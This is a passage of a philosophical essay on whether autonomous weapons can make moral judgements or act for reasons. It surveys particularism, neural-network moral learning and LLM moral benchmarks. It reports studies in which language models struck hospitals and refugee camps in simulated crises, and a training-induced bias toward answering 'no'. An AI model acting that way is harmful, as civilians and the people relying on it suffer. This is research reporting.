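McDowell was writing about people. To extend his thesis to machines, Purves and colleagues draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence research. Much of that research assumed that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour by following formal rules. Dreyfus was deeply sceptical of this, because he thought that human decisions draw on tacit, intuitive knowledge, like a cyclist's knowledge of how to balance, which no list of instructions could replicate. Purves and colleagues apply this to moral deliberation. They leave open whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together,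 but they think that a computer could have none of these.

The word "rules" can mean two things in this argument. Every computer program consists of rules in the sense that each step follows mechanically from the one before, but these need not be rules about the program's subject. A chess program may castle early because of its arithmetic, without containing a maxim such as "castle early". Similarly, a program might reach sound moral verdicts without containing any moral principles that somebody could state, so if step 1 refers to such principles, it may well be false. If step 1 refers to mechanical procedures of any kind, it is true, but then step 2 has to mean that no such procedure could reach sound moral verdicts. That would be a claim about the limits of computation, which neither McDowell nor Dancy argues for. Its defenders would have to explain why human brains, which presumably obey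 physical laws, are not subject to the same limits.

Danaher makes a similar complaint. He mentions two techniques that might avoid the need to write the principles down. One is machine learning, where the machine infers its own principles from sample cases, and the other is emulating a human brain in software. He does not claim that either will work.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that even a machine that infers its own principles cannot match human moral reasoning. He bases this on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This seems to be the wrong kind of limit, because it concerns a method that would have to work for all programs, and no soldier has such a method either. An engineer can also always program a weapon to hold fire if it has not reached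 a verdict within two seconds.

### Whether morality has a code after all

Generalists, who think that morality is best understood in terms of principles, reject step 2. Väyrynen observes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that most of us accept that everyday principles need refining to deal with exceptions. "Do not hurt others" needs an exception for self-defence, but it is natural to think that some similar principle is correct.

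Generalists also deny that holism supports the thesis, because a code can include the conditions under which a reason counts. In the ambush example, the rule might be that a raised arm is a reason to hold fire unless the enemy has been using the gesture to deceive. One could also say that the real reason to hold fire was always that the man had given up, and that giving up still counts in favour of holding fire.

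Chappell argues that every reason implies a rule. If someone has a reason to act in certain circumstances, then an exactly similar person in exactly similar circumstances has the same reason. On this view, particularists and generalists disagree only about how detailed the rules are. That may be right, but an engineer cannot use a rule that covers only exact duplicates of a single case. Chappell is more persuasive in defending ordinary rule-following against the charge that it is mechanical. People often reach their best judgements by weighing one principle against another, as when someone thinks, "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency."

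*Principled Ethics* (Ridge and McKeever 2006) defends "generalism as a regulative ideal", roughly the view that we should keep trying to bring our moral knowledge under principles. It argues that wise people can reliably judge new cases only if morality has a pattern, with a finite number of considerations that can be reasons and a finite number of conditions that determine whether they count as reasons in a given case. Critics reply that this overestimates wise people, who may judge well only in situations fairly like those they know. If so, we need no complete set of principles to explain their success.

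It is hard to say who is right. But even if Ridge and McKeever are, an engineer needs the actual code, and nobody has written it. So a generalist can believe that moral principles exist and still doubt that we can program them.

Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way as well. It seems to follow that a complete table pairing each possible situation with the right verdict exists in the abstract. Neither side of the debate counts this table as a set of principles, because it would be extremely long and would explain nothing. But a munition's sensors can produce only finitely many readings in thirty minutes, so a table pairing each reading with the best response would be finite. Nobody could write it, because filling in each row would take the judgement that the table was supposed to replace. This suggests that the thesis, as applied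 to weapons, is about the limits of what people could work out and write down. Those limits are still a serious obstacle, but a less mysterious one than an impossibility in the nature of morality.

### Rules that are good enough

Even if the thesis is true and every code sometimes gives the wrong verdict, a code might not do so often. Aristotle held that moral generalisations are true "for the most part", and a weapon whose rules were right for the most part might be right more often than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier.

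Lucas (2013), a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, asks why we should debate machines with something like human moral cognition when simpler ones would do. He thinks a weapon has to work reliably, safely and in full compliance with international law. MacIntosh (2017) goes further and argues that human morality and law are already so much like automata that robots lack no crucial feature. This seems overstated, since we expect judges to notice when the wording of a statute leads to an absurd result. But we also want judges to apply the law in the same way to everyone, and a machine might be rather good at that.

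McDowell's claim is about a whole moral outlook, which covers friendship and parties as well as killing. A weapon needs only a fragment of that outlook, which may be codifiable even if the whole is not. A gun that defends a ship against missiles probably needs only a few rules about speed and heading. The farmland munition needs a larger fragment because there are people inside its targets, and the man on the hull shows how quickly a simple rule can become inadequate. A weapon meant to pick out fighters in a crowded town would need a much larger fragment.

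The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines could one day comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do, partly because they would not be angry or afraid. Schieman finds it hard to imagine a better moral reason for adopting such weapons than their potential to reduce avoidable harm in war. Whether a particular weapon can reduce that harm in a particular task is an empirical question, and differs greatly from the question of whether morality as a whole can be reduced to rules.

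Purves and colleagues can answer that reliability does not matter if whatever chooses whom to kill must be able to judge morally. This answer relies heavily on step 4, which they do not defend separately in this argument. As Danaher presents it, the background is a principle of just war theory that those who act in war should be moral agents. The principle is plausible for soldiers, but it is less clear that it extends to everything that affects who dies. When an artillery crew shells a trench, the officer judges that the trench is a legitimate target, and nobody makes a judgement about each man in it. Most people who accept that war can be just also accept this. Now suppose that the shell could recognise stretcher-bearers and steer away from them. It would then be choosing, in a sense, among the people in the trench, and step 4 would count against it even though it killed fewer people who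 ought to be safe. A defender might say that there is still something wrong with using this shell that is not wrong with using the ordinary one, but that claim needs an argument.

Heller, like Robillard, rejects step 5. He argues that the objection about moral judgement has to assume that the weapon "decides", which he considers a misuse of the word. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that machines transform the role of human decision-makers even if they do not decide as humans do. The reply is fair, and the objection can be restated without the disputed word. The officer who sends out the munition does not know about the man on the hull, and no person is there when a judgement about him is needed.

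### An objection in principle

Purves and colleagues intend their argument as an in-principle objection. It may still seem contingent, because moral judgement might turn out to be codifiable, or machines might turn out to be capable of uncodifiable judgement. They accept that they could be mistaken on both points, but say that if they are right, their claims apply to all future artificial intelligence and "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

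Danaher partly agrees. He accepts that calling an objection contingent merely because its premises could be false achieves little, since almost any objection could be called contingent for that reason. He argues instead that the premises here rest on "deeply uncertain" metaphysical assumptions. He finds the anti-codifiability thesis somewhat plausible but is not certain of it, and he doubts that anyone could prove it well enough to persuade everyone to reject autonomous weapons. He is even more sceptical of claims about what artificial intelligence can never do, because such claims tend to be disproven.

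Even if Purves and colleagues are right that their thesis is necessarily true if it is true at all, Danaher may be right about how far an argument can rely on it. An unproved conjecture in arithmetic is also necessarily true if it is true at all, but that gives nobody a reason to be confident in it. Purves and colleagues also claim more than they need. The weapons they have in mind are sophisticated but narrow, unable to play chess or diagnose an illness, and it would be enough for their purposes if nobody could ever build a weapon capable of moral judgement in the actual world, which Danaher himself suspects is the case.

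Uncertainty about whether machines can make moral judgements can also count against autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks it about as likely as not that a machine can make such judgements should not assume that it can. If killing without moral judgement would be a serious wrong, even a moderate chance of it is a reason for caution. This conclusion is weaker than the one Purves and colleagues wanted, but it does not require settling the metaphysics of moral judgement.

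### Three kinds of mistake

Even if a machine can never make moral judgements, it may still get better results than someone who can. Purves and colleagues take this objection seriously and discuss it using the same distinction between empirical, practical and moral mistakes as Skerker and colleagues. The sergeant makes an empirical mistake if she takes the pale cloth for a grenade, and a practical one if she decides to hold fire but gives the order a second too late. She makes a moral mistake if she knows the man is surrendering but shoots him anyway because she doesn't want to guard prisoners.

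Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than humans, since machines do not get tired or distracted and react almost instantly. They make the same point about driverless cars. This comparison is awkward for them, because they hope to find an objection to autonomous weapons that does not also rule out useful civilian machines. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that almost every argument against the weapons also applies to the cars. Cars too have to cope with unwritten rules, follow a police officer's hand signals and perhaps judge when it is all right to exceed the speed limit slightly. If moral judgement cannot be codified, that is a problem for driverless cars as well. Only step 4, which concerns choosing whom to kill, could distinguish the weapons from the cars, and even a car may face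 an emergency in which somebody will die whichever way it turns.

Danaher tests the objection with an invented case. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misidentifies people, so he selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon cannot use moral reasons, but it is fast and accurate and selects an inappropriate target only 5% of the time. Danaher questions whether we should prefer the soldier.

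Over 1,000 selections each, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. Even if all 50 of the weapon's errors were moral mistakes and all 200 of the soldier's were empirical or practical, preferring the soldier on this basis would mean treating a moral mistake as more than four times as bad as one of the others. It is hard to see why it would be, since a farmer who dies because a soldier took his spade for a rifle has lost as much as one who dies because a machine had a bad rule. Real soldiers also make moral mistakes, out of anger or a desire for revenge, so the assumption favours the soldier.

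The case is less decisive in practice, because Danaher can stipulate the two error rates, whereas an army would have to estimate them from tests. If the anti-codifiability thesis is true, the weapon's rules will tend to fail in cases that the testers did not think of. Suppose that the weapon errs 5% of the time in ordinary cases but 60% of the time in unusual ones, such as ambiguous surrenders, while the soldier errs 20% and 30% of the time. The weapon then errs less often overall only if fewer than a third of the cases are unusual. An enemy who learned which situations cause the weapon to err could deliberately create more of them. So the thesis may matter most as a warning against trusting a low error rate outside the conditions in which it was measured.

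Purves and colleagues grant some of the force of Danaher's kind of case. They allow that the reason against autonomous weapons could be outweighed if the weapons did significantly better than human soldiers, so they could accept that one should send the machine when it would pick a quarter as many wrong targets. They would add that something is still wrong with sending it, mainly on the separate ground that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons even when it picks the right target.

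## Moral judgement learned from examples

The first step of Purves and colleagues' argument makes sense if one imagines a programmer writing down one condition after another. Engineers rarely build image classifiers that way any more. They collect and label examples, then use a training procedure to find a pattern that connects the examples with their labels. If a machine could learn moral judgement this way, the programmer could collect pictures of surrenders instead of endlessly adding exceptions to the rule about the white cloth.

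### How a network learns to classify

Suppose engineers want the farmland munition to recognise surrender. They gather thousands of pictures of vehicle crews, and experienced officers label each one "hold fire" or "attack". A neural network turns each picture into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers of the same kind until it produces a single score. At first the weights, and therefore the scores, are random. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure compares the scores with the officers' labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network's scores usually match the officers' judgements, even on many new pictures, although no one has programmed in a rule about what a white cloth means.

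The intermediate layers matter for particularism. A network without them only adds up its inputs, so a raised arm counts by the same amount in every case, which is what Dancy denies. Now let A be 1 if an enemy soldier has raised his arms and 0 if he hasn't, and add an intermediate unit, h, that equals 1 only if he has raised his arms *and* his unit has been using the gesture to start ambushes. The network could then compute:

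score for holding fire = 2A − 4h

A raised arm adds 2 to the case for holding fire if there have been no ambushes and subtracts 2 if there have. Large networks have billions of weights, so the effect of one feature can depend on many others.

A particularist might well welcome this, because a network seems to have at least the beginnings of the trained sensitivity that McDowell ascribes to a kind person. Dancy himself suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn morality without principles.

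A particularist can accept that a network classifies moral cases well without giving up particularism. One could object that the network's weights are a code, since there are finitely many of them and the machine applies them mechanically, using arithmetic a clerk could do on paper. But McDowell and Dancy deny that anyone could state a moral outlook as principles, and a list of a billion numbers is not a statement of principles, because nobody could read it and learn why the crew's surrender matters.

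Purves and colleagues are in a harder position, because they need the thesis to rule machines out. A network that judged well would refute their first step if its weights do not count as rules, and their second step if they do. Every network so far has, like every person, occasionally reached the kind of bad verdict that McDowell expected from any code.

### Guarini's networks and Delphi

Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die, each with a motive, such as self-defence, or a consequence. The network learned to label the cases acceptable or unacceptable, and could then classify new cases. Guarini concluded that some non-trivial classification is possible without consulting moral principles.

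Guarini was less encouraging about *re*classification. Someone who has judged two cases differently may notice that they are alike and ask what difference could justify the two verdicts. If there is none, one verdict has to change. Guarini argued that principles best explain this process, which his network lacked. The network's task was also easy, because he had already chosen which features to include in the descriptions.

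Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), was much larger. They trained a language model with 11 billion weights on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. People who checked its answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time without this training. Delphi could also handle some changes of context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

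Once the public could try Delphi, users soon found that it would approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Apparently, a pleasant phrase that usually accompanied acceptable acts could outweigh everything else in the sentence. This failure was hard to foresee from Delphi's 92% score on typical cases.

### Weapons as moral learners

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, by the philosopher Don Howard, argues for building weapons that learn in this way. Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, which limits the usefulness of designs like Ronald Arkin's that check each attack against programmed rules. He would keep the rules but add neural networks that acquire "habits of moral response", much as children do. He draws on virtue ethics, which holds that people become just or courageous largely through practice.

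Armies already train recruits partly by example, using drills in which some figures are threats and others are not, and a good sergeant presumably learns to recognise surrender more from experience than from a manual. But on Aristotle's view, habit is only the beginning of virtue, and a virtuous person also comes to understand why to act well. A child can ask why hitting is wrong, and sometimes shows that a parent's correction was unfair, whereas a network is trained to match every label as if it were correct. If the officers who label the examples are too quick to see young men as threats, the network will learn this too.

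Howard also considers the objection that people disagree about which morality to teach. He thinks moral diversity among robots is generally valuable, and that a consensus already exists for war, since almost every state accepts the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. States do agree on these principles, but training requires agreement about particular cases. Two officers who both accept proportionality may still disagree about whether destroying a particular bridge is worth the lives of five civilians.

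### How well language models judge

The best evidence on learned moral judgement now comes from language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then receive further training in how to respond. Good results on written dilemmas would not show that a munition could judge well, because answering them is very different from watching a field through a sensor. Poor results would be more worrying, because a written dilemma already supplies much of the information that a munition would have to perceive for itself.

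Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from the philosopher who writes an advice column in the *New York Times*. But such ratings partly measure how persuasive the advice is, and fluent advice can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse on a harder test that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Standard vignettes tend to make the relevant facts obvious, so they don't test the ability to notice them, which McDowell thought was the most important part of judgement.

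Some of the same researchers have since become more optimistic. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 cases to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first without distractions and then with emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation added. The distractions often changed the number of features listed but had little effect on their content. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the two lists averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases.

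This is probably real progress, but the earlier study measured how good the answers were, and the later one measured how stable they were. A model that overlooked the same crucial fact every time would look very stable. Kilov and colleagues also warn against inferring practical competence from competence with written cases.

### Wording and inaction

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes in presentation as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about such judgements do not hold up.

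In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran further studies with 474 and 491 people. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

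Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the biases appeared in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version without chatbot training. This should worry Howard, because it suggests that training meant to improve a model's conduct can instil an unintended habit.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will kill it to end its suffering only if the driver says so. In the other version, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to intervening both times has chosen opposite outcomes for the deer. Eight models showed this pattern in between 6% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (the small Gemma-3-12B). Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, scored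 between 6% and 25%. Larger models showed it less often than smaller ones from the same family, with the rate for Llama 3.1 falling from 49% to 11%. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories disagree.

Whether a preference for inaction is a good trait in a weapon depends on what happens by default. Inaction spares the crew if the munition is still circling, but kills them if it is already diving and would have to break off its attack.

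Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Asking the eight models to state a general moral principle before answering lowered the average rate from 30% to 21%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 14%. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised the rate to 40%. The improvement from stating a principle is a slight problem for particularists, since it suggests that principles can make learned judgement more consistent, as Guarini might have expected. But both methods that lowered the rate also made the models intervene more often in both versions, so part of the improvement came from replacing one bias with another.

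The most detailed evidence on recent models is in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The models' numerical ratings of courses of action were fairly stable across phrasings, but their yes-or-no answers changed with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels. The newest models were not the least affected. When GPT-5.6-Luna answered without extended reasoning, it seemed almost unbiased on a standard test with reversed questions, but a more thorough test found a strong bias towards the affirmative verdict, however it was labelled. Letting the models write their decisions in their own words mostly avoided the problem. Separate models could almost always tell which option had been chosen, and the choices agreed well with the numerical ratings.

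So these models seem to have something like stable moral views, and a careful designer could probably elicit them. But Huang also found that the distortions were largest where a model was close to undecided, while the answers in clear cases stayed the same however the question was put. A weapon needs judgement most in unclear cases, like that of the man on the hull.

### Tests on the law of war

Language models can answer basic questions about the laws of war quite accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Reported scores ranged from 81% to 95%, with lower accuracy on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5 Mini. The questions are not very demanding, however.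 One is about the handling of generals' financial disclosure forms, and each has only three options and an answer taken directly from the source text.

The same GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models controlled the countries involved and chose from 30 diplomatic and military actions, half of which were strikes. GPT-4o struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about a third of its runs. LLaMA-3.1 did so in two thirds and Gemini-2.5 in one sixth. The strikes also tended to become more harmful as a crisis went on. Drinkall acknowledges that including so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, but GPT-4o still did not reliably follow the rule of distinction, which it could pick out in an exam.

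Newer models did better in *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the opportunities to break it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Most violations occurred because a model failed to identify a legal constraint that applied. Three language models did the scoring, using checklists from military lawyers. Two of them were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the top scores may be somewhat too high. The scenarios also differ from Drinkall's, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the models. All three studies tested models as planners or advisers, not the software that guides a munition.

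### Inspecting and certifying what a machine has learned

If a rule-based weapon attacks a surrendering crew, an engineer can find the rule that allowed it, but a trained network may have no such rule. Arkin objects to learned morality for this reason. He thinks a moral machine must at least be able to justify its choices, and that operators must be able to predict what it will do.

Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are often rationalisations after the fact. He adds that research on explaining networks' outputs is making good progress. The comparison is fair up to a point, but commanders know from experience how frightened or exhausted soldiers go wrong, and one soldier's strange judgement usually affects only that soldier's actions. An army might load the same weights into ten thousand munitions, which would then all make the same strange mistake.

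Howard would certify weapons by testing them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol already requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Howard proposes detailed standards for each kind of weapon and demonstrations in realistic scenarios, like those that regulators use for aircraft control systems. A missile that attacks tanks within a set area would only need to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, while a sentry at a checkpoint would need to pass much harder tests.

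Testing is sensible, and for narrow tasks it may be enough. If a weapon handles *n* independent test cases without a mistake, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. After it handles 3,000 staged surrenders correctly, they could be fairly sure that it errs less than once in a thousand times, but only for surrenders like the staged ones. Delphi's failures came from phrases that its test questions did not contain.

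The army also has to deploy the same version that was tested. A munition has little room for computing hardware, so engineers may need to compress a network by storing its weights less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to three small language models, legal compliance fell sharply. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 31% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. Updates raise a similar problem. Huang describes a case in which a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. An army could avoid this by freezing a weapon's software, but then the weapon could not learn from its mistakes, and each retraining would require new tests. Howard concedes that states can already evade review by describing a new weapon as a minor modification of an old one.

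### Matching verdicts and understanding them

Even a network that passed every test might only be good at predicting what officers would say. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks argues that predicting people's moral verdicts is different from making moral judgements. Someone who makes a moral judgement can step back from an inclination and ask whether acting on it would be right, but a network trained to match labels cannot ask whether the labels were right. Sparks adds that a particularist machine, which does without principles, would have the same problem. He does not rule out machines capable of moral judgement, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

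Language models make the difference harder to see because they can question an instruction and explain a verdict in their own words. Semler counts both abilities as part of moral understanding. But an explanation is evidence of understanding only if the considerations it mentions led to the verdict. If swapping the printed order of "yes" and "no" changes the verdict, it depended at least partly on that order.

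Understanding is useful because someone who knows why surrender matters can recognise a form of it they have never seen. If this were the only reason to want understanding, a weapon that matched good officers' verdicts in both old and new cases would be good enough. Once machines can learn from examples, the anti-codifiability thesis gives little reason to think that engineers could not build such a weapon.

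Purves and colleagues would still object to a weapon whose verdicts were always right, so their argument must require the weapon to understand morality, or do something close to it. Whether morality can be put into rules then hardly matters, because a weapon that applied a complete and correct moral code without understanding it would be open to the same objection.

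## Acting for the right reasons

In their second argument, Purves and colleagues concede almost everything that defenders of autonomous weapons hope for. Suppose that engineers build a weapon whose choices match a good soldier's in every case, including ambiguous surrenders. The good soldier fires at an enemy vehicle because its crew are attacking her unit and she sees no gentler way to stop them. The weapon would fire at the same vehicle at the same moment but, according to Purves and colleagues, for no reason at all. They think that this alone counts against using it. In outline, they argue:

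1. Whatever decides whom to kill in war should act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons.
3. Therefore, there is a strong moral reason against letting an autonomous weapon decide whom to kill.

This argument does not depend on the anti-codifiability thesis, but Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls it unsound. The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, so if Simpson is right, at least one premise is probably false.

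### Right intention

The first premise has a long history. In a tradition that goes back to Augustine, just war theorists require a state that goes to war to have a *right intention*. The Simons Center (2026) includes this among its conditions for going to war, alongside a just cause and a competent authority. A government that repels an invasion only because it wants the invader's oil fields has a just cause but the wrong intention.

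Autonomous weapons do not start wars, so Purves and colleagues have to extend the requirement to the people who do the fighting. They cite Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support, and compare soldiers to police officers, whose intentions we judge even when they act in an official role. In an example they borrow, a man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while a man who gives her flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully. Likewise, a soldier who kills to protect his comrades and one who kills for pleasure may perform morally different acts, even if their outward behavior is the same.

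### What it takes to act for a reason

The second premise is compatible with an engineer being able to explain why a weapon attacked, because a reason that explains an action need not be a consideration the agent acted on. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of missing a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping explains his absence, but he acts on it only if, say, he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, objects that machines do have reasons for their decisions, even if these are hard to determine and unlike human ones. He may only be pointing to explanatory reasons, which Purves and colleagues can accept.

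They consider two accounts of acting for a reason. On Donald Davidson's account, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. For example, the soldier wants to protect her unit and believes that destroying the vehicle will do so. On the other account, she acts for a reason when she takes some fact to count in favour of what she does. T. M. Scanlon describes this as something like a belief that the fact is a reason. Mark Schroeder describes it as a kind of salience, where she finds herself thinking about the fact when she considers the action.

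Both accounts require attitudes, and Purves and colleagues think machines have none. They acknowledge that some people expect engineers to replicate a human mind one day, but cite thought experiments by Ned Block and John Searle, among others, against this view. In Searle's thought experiment, a man follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

This is convincing for the farmland munition, which has nothing much like a belief about the crew, but less so for the hypothetical weapon that chooses as well as a good soldier. Many philosophers think that a belief is, roughly, any state that responds to evidence and combines with goals to produce action. A weapon that kept track of who was fighting, noticed that a crew had given up and changed its plan accordingly would have such states. It might even take the surrender to count against attacking, in Scanlon's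 sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a useful military robot would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly, which would make its behaviour still more like that of someone who acts for reasons.

Purves and colleagues can reply that such a weapon would only behave as if it had attitudes. They may be right, but their second premise would then depend on a disputed theory of mind. As with codifiability, that makes the premise a risky basis for a confident claim about all future machines.

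### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Suppose, though, that the weapon really has no reasons. Purves and colleagues use two cases to show why this matters.

The first example is about a racist soldier whose country is fighting a just war of self-defence. He joins up because he hates the enemy's people and wants to kill them. He kills many enemy soldiers and always obeys the laws of war. Purves and colleagues expect us to find something wrong with sending him to fight, and say the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons.

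A weapon has no hatred, however, so Purves and colleagues add a sociopathic soldier. He does not enjoy hurting people, but the fact that an act would harm someone never strikes him as a reason against it. He joins the army in a just war, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without recognising that their suffering is bad. He obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, but not for moral reasons. Madock describes him as killing "indiscriminately", which would be a different and much easier case. Purves and colleagues argue that if it is troubling to send this soldier to war, it should be just as troubling to send an autonomous weapon.

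The unease may have other sources. Most people who hate the enemy cannot be trusted with prisoners, and most of us would worry about what the sociopath will do when his orders change or when he comes home. We are meant to ignore these dangers when we judge the cases, but that is hard to do. Unlike the weapon, the sociopath also has reasons of a sort, since he enjoys following orders and lets other people die for that enjoyment without a second thought.

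Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) objects more generally that judging robots by a standard based on a capacity for moral respect is a category mistake, because they lack that capacity. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood similarly argues that people who ask what we would require of a human doing the same job are confusing the principles for soldiers with the principles for weapons.

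This point weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, it would be a category mistake to accuse the coin of indifference, but the defendants could still complain that the court had left the decision to something that could not consider their cases. Purves and colleagues can make the same complaint about armies that use autonomous weapons. However, much of what is wrong with using the coin is that it gets the sentences wrong, while their imagined weapon always picks the right targets, so the complaint is considerably weaker in the weapon's case.

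### Tolerating bad soldiers and recruiting them

Real armies contain some racists and some sociopaths, but few people conclude that it is wrong for those armies to fight. Purves and colleagues regard the presence of such soldiers as regrettable but perhaps unavoidable, since it is often difficult to screen them out. They think a national policy of deploying large numbers of sociopaths is quite different, and they compare using autonomous weapons to such a policy. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as a matter of policy, using the Confederacy in the American Civil War as a hypothetical example. Such a state endorses the soldiers' motives, so it can't dismiss them as private failings.

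The distinction between toleration and policy is a good one, since a police force that fails to spot every bully is better than one that recruits them. But a policy of sending racists is wrong largely because it expresses contempt for the people they hate, and a state can use autonomous weapons without any such contempt. The sociopaths are a closer comparison. If a country recruited them because trials had shown that they spared more surrendering enemies than other soldiers did, the policy would still be uncomfortable, but the country would have a decent reason for it. If acting without reasons is wrong, adopting it as a policy is worse than tolerating it, but the distinction cannot establish that it is wrong.

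### No reasons or bad reasons

Human soldiers often fall short of the standard too. Defense One's article points out that very few soldiers think about the moral worth of their enemies each time they pull a trigger, and that some act from hatred or anger. Wood cites survey evidence that disrespectful attitudes towards civilians are not rare. Although an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, it also cannot kill out of hatred, anger or disrespect.

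Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, prefers a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons to regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. He thinks reasons alone would favour human soldiers only if they were ideal, and that even then a weapon that preserved more lives might be preferable.

Whether he is right about regular troops depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that a share *p* of soldiers' killings are for the right reasons and the rest are for the wrong ones. Let *b* be how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason, and *c* how bad it is to kill for none, in both cases compared with killing for the right reason. Then, as far as reasons go, the weapon is better if

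(1 − *p*) × *b* > *c*

If soldiers kill for the right reasons nine times in ten, the weapon is preferable only if killing for a wrong reason is more than ten times as bad as killing for no reason. If they do so half the time, it has to be more than twice as bad. Someone who sees nothing wrong with killing for no reason (*c* = 0) will agree with Young if even one soldier has a bad motive. Purves and colleagues think *c* is substantial, so they can resist his conclusion, but only for armies whose soldiers mostly have good motives. This calculation is crude, since a soldier who fires partly to save a friend and partly in revenge doesn't fit neatly into either group.

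Removing the soldiers' motives also does not remove those of the other people involved. *Crimes of Dispassion* cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that people could become "like screws in a machine", contributing to acts they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could. An officer who sends out a weapon without malice may still give little thought to the people it will kill.

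### The commander's reasons

That officer might supply the reasons the weapon lacks. Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, because the chain of command makes them responsible rather than their soldiers. He adds that the resemblance to the sociopathic soldier is intended, since armies want weapons without a moral sense that will follow directions precisely. This is hardly a defence, as an army might want obedient sociopaths for the same reason. Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the weapon decides nothing. If so, the only reasons to assess are again those of the people behind it.

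The officer who launched the farmland munition had a good reason, because enemy armour was crossing the fields and somebody had to stop it. But this was a reason to attack the vehicles in general, and it may not extend to a particular crew who have given up. Karhu and Francis observe in *Getting Machines to Do Your Dirty Work* that people who program an autonomous system may have a justification that depends on not knowing who will gain or lose from it. A person acting when the system carries out its program might lack that justification. So it may be right to launch the munition even though anyone in the field twenty minutes later would have no good reason to attack.

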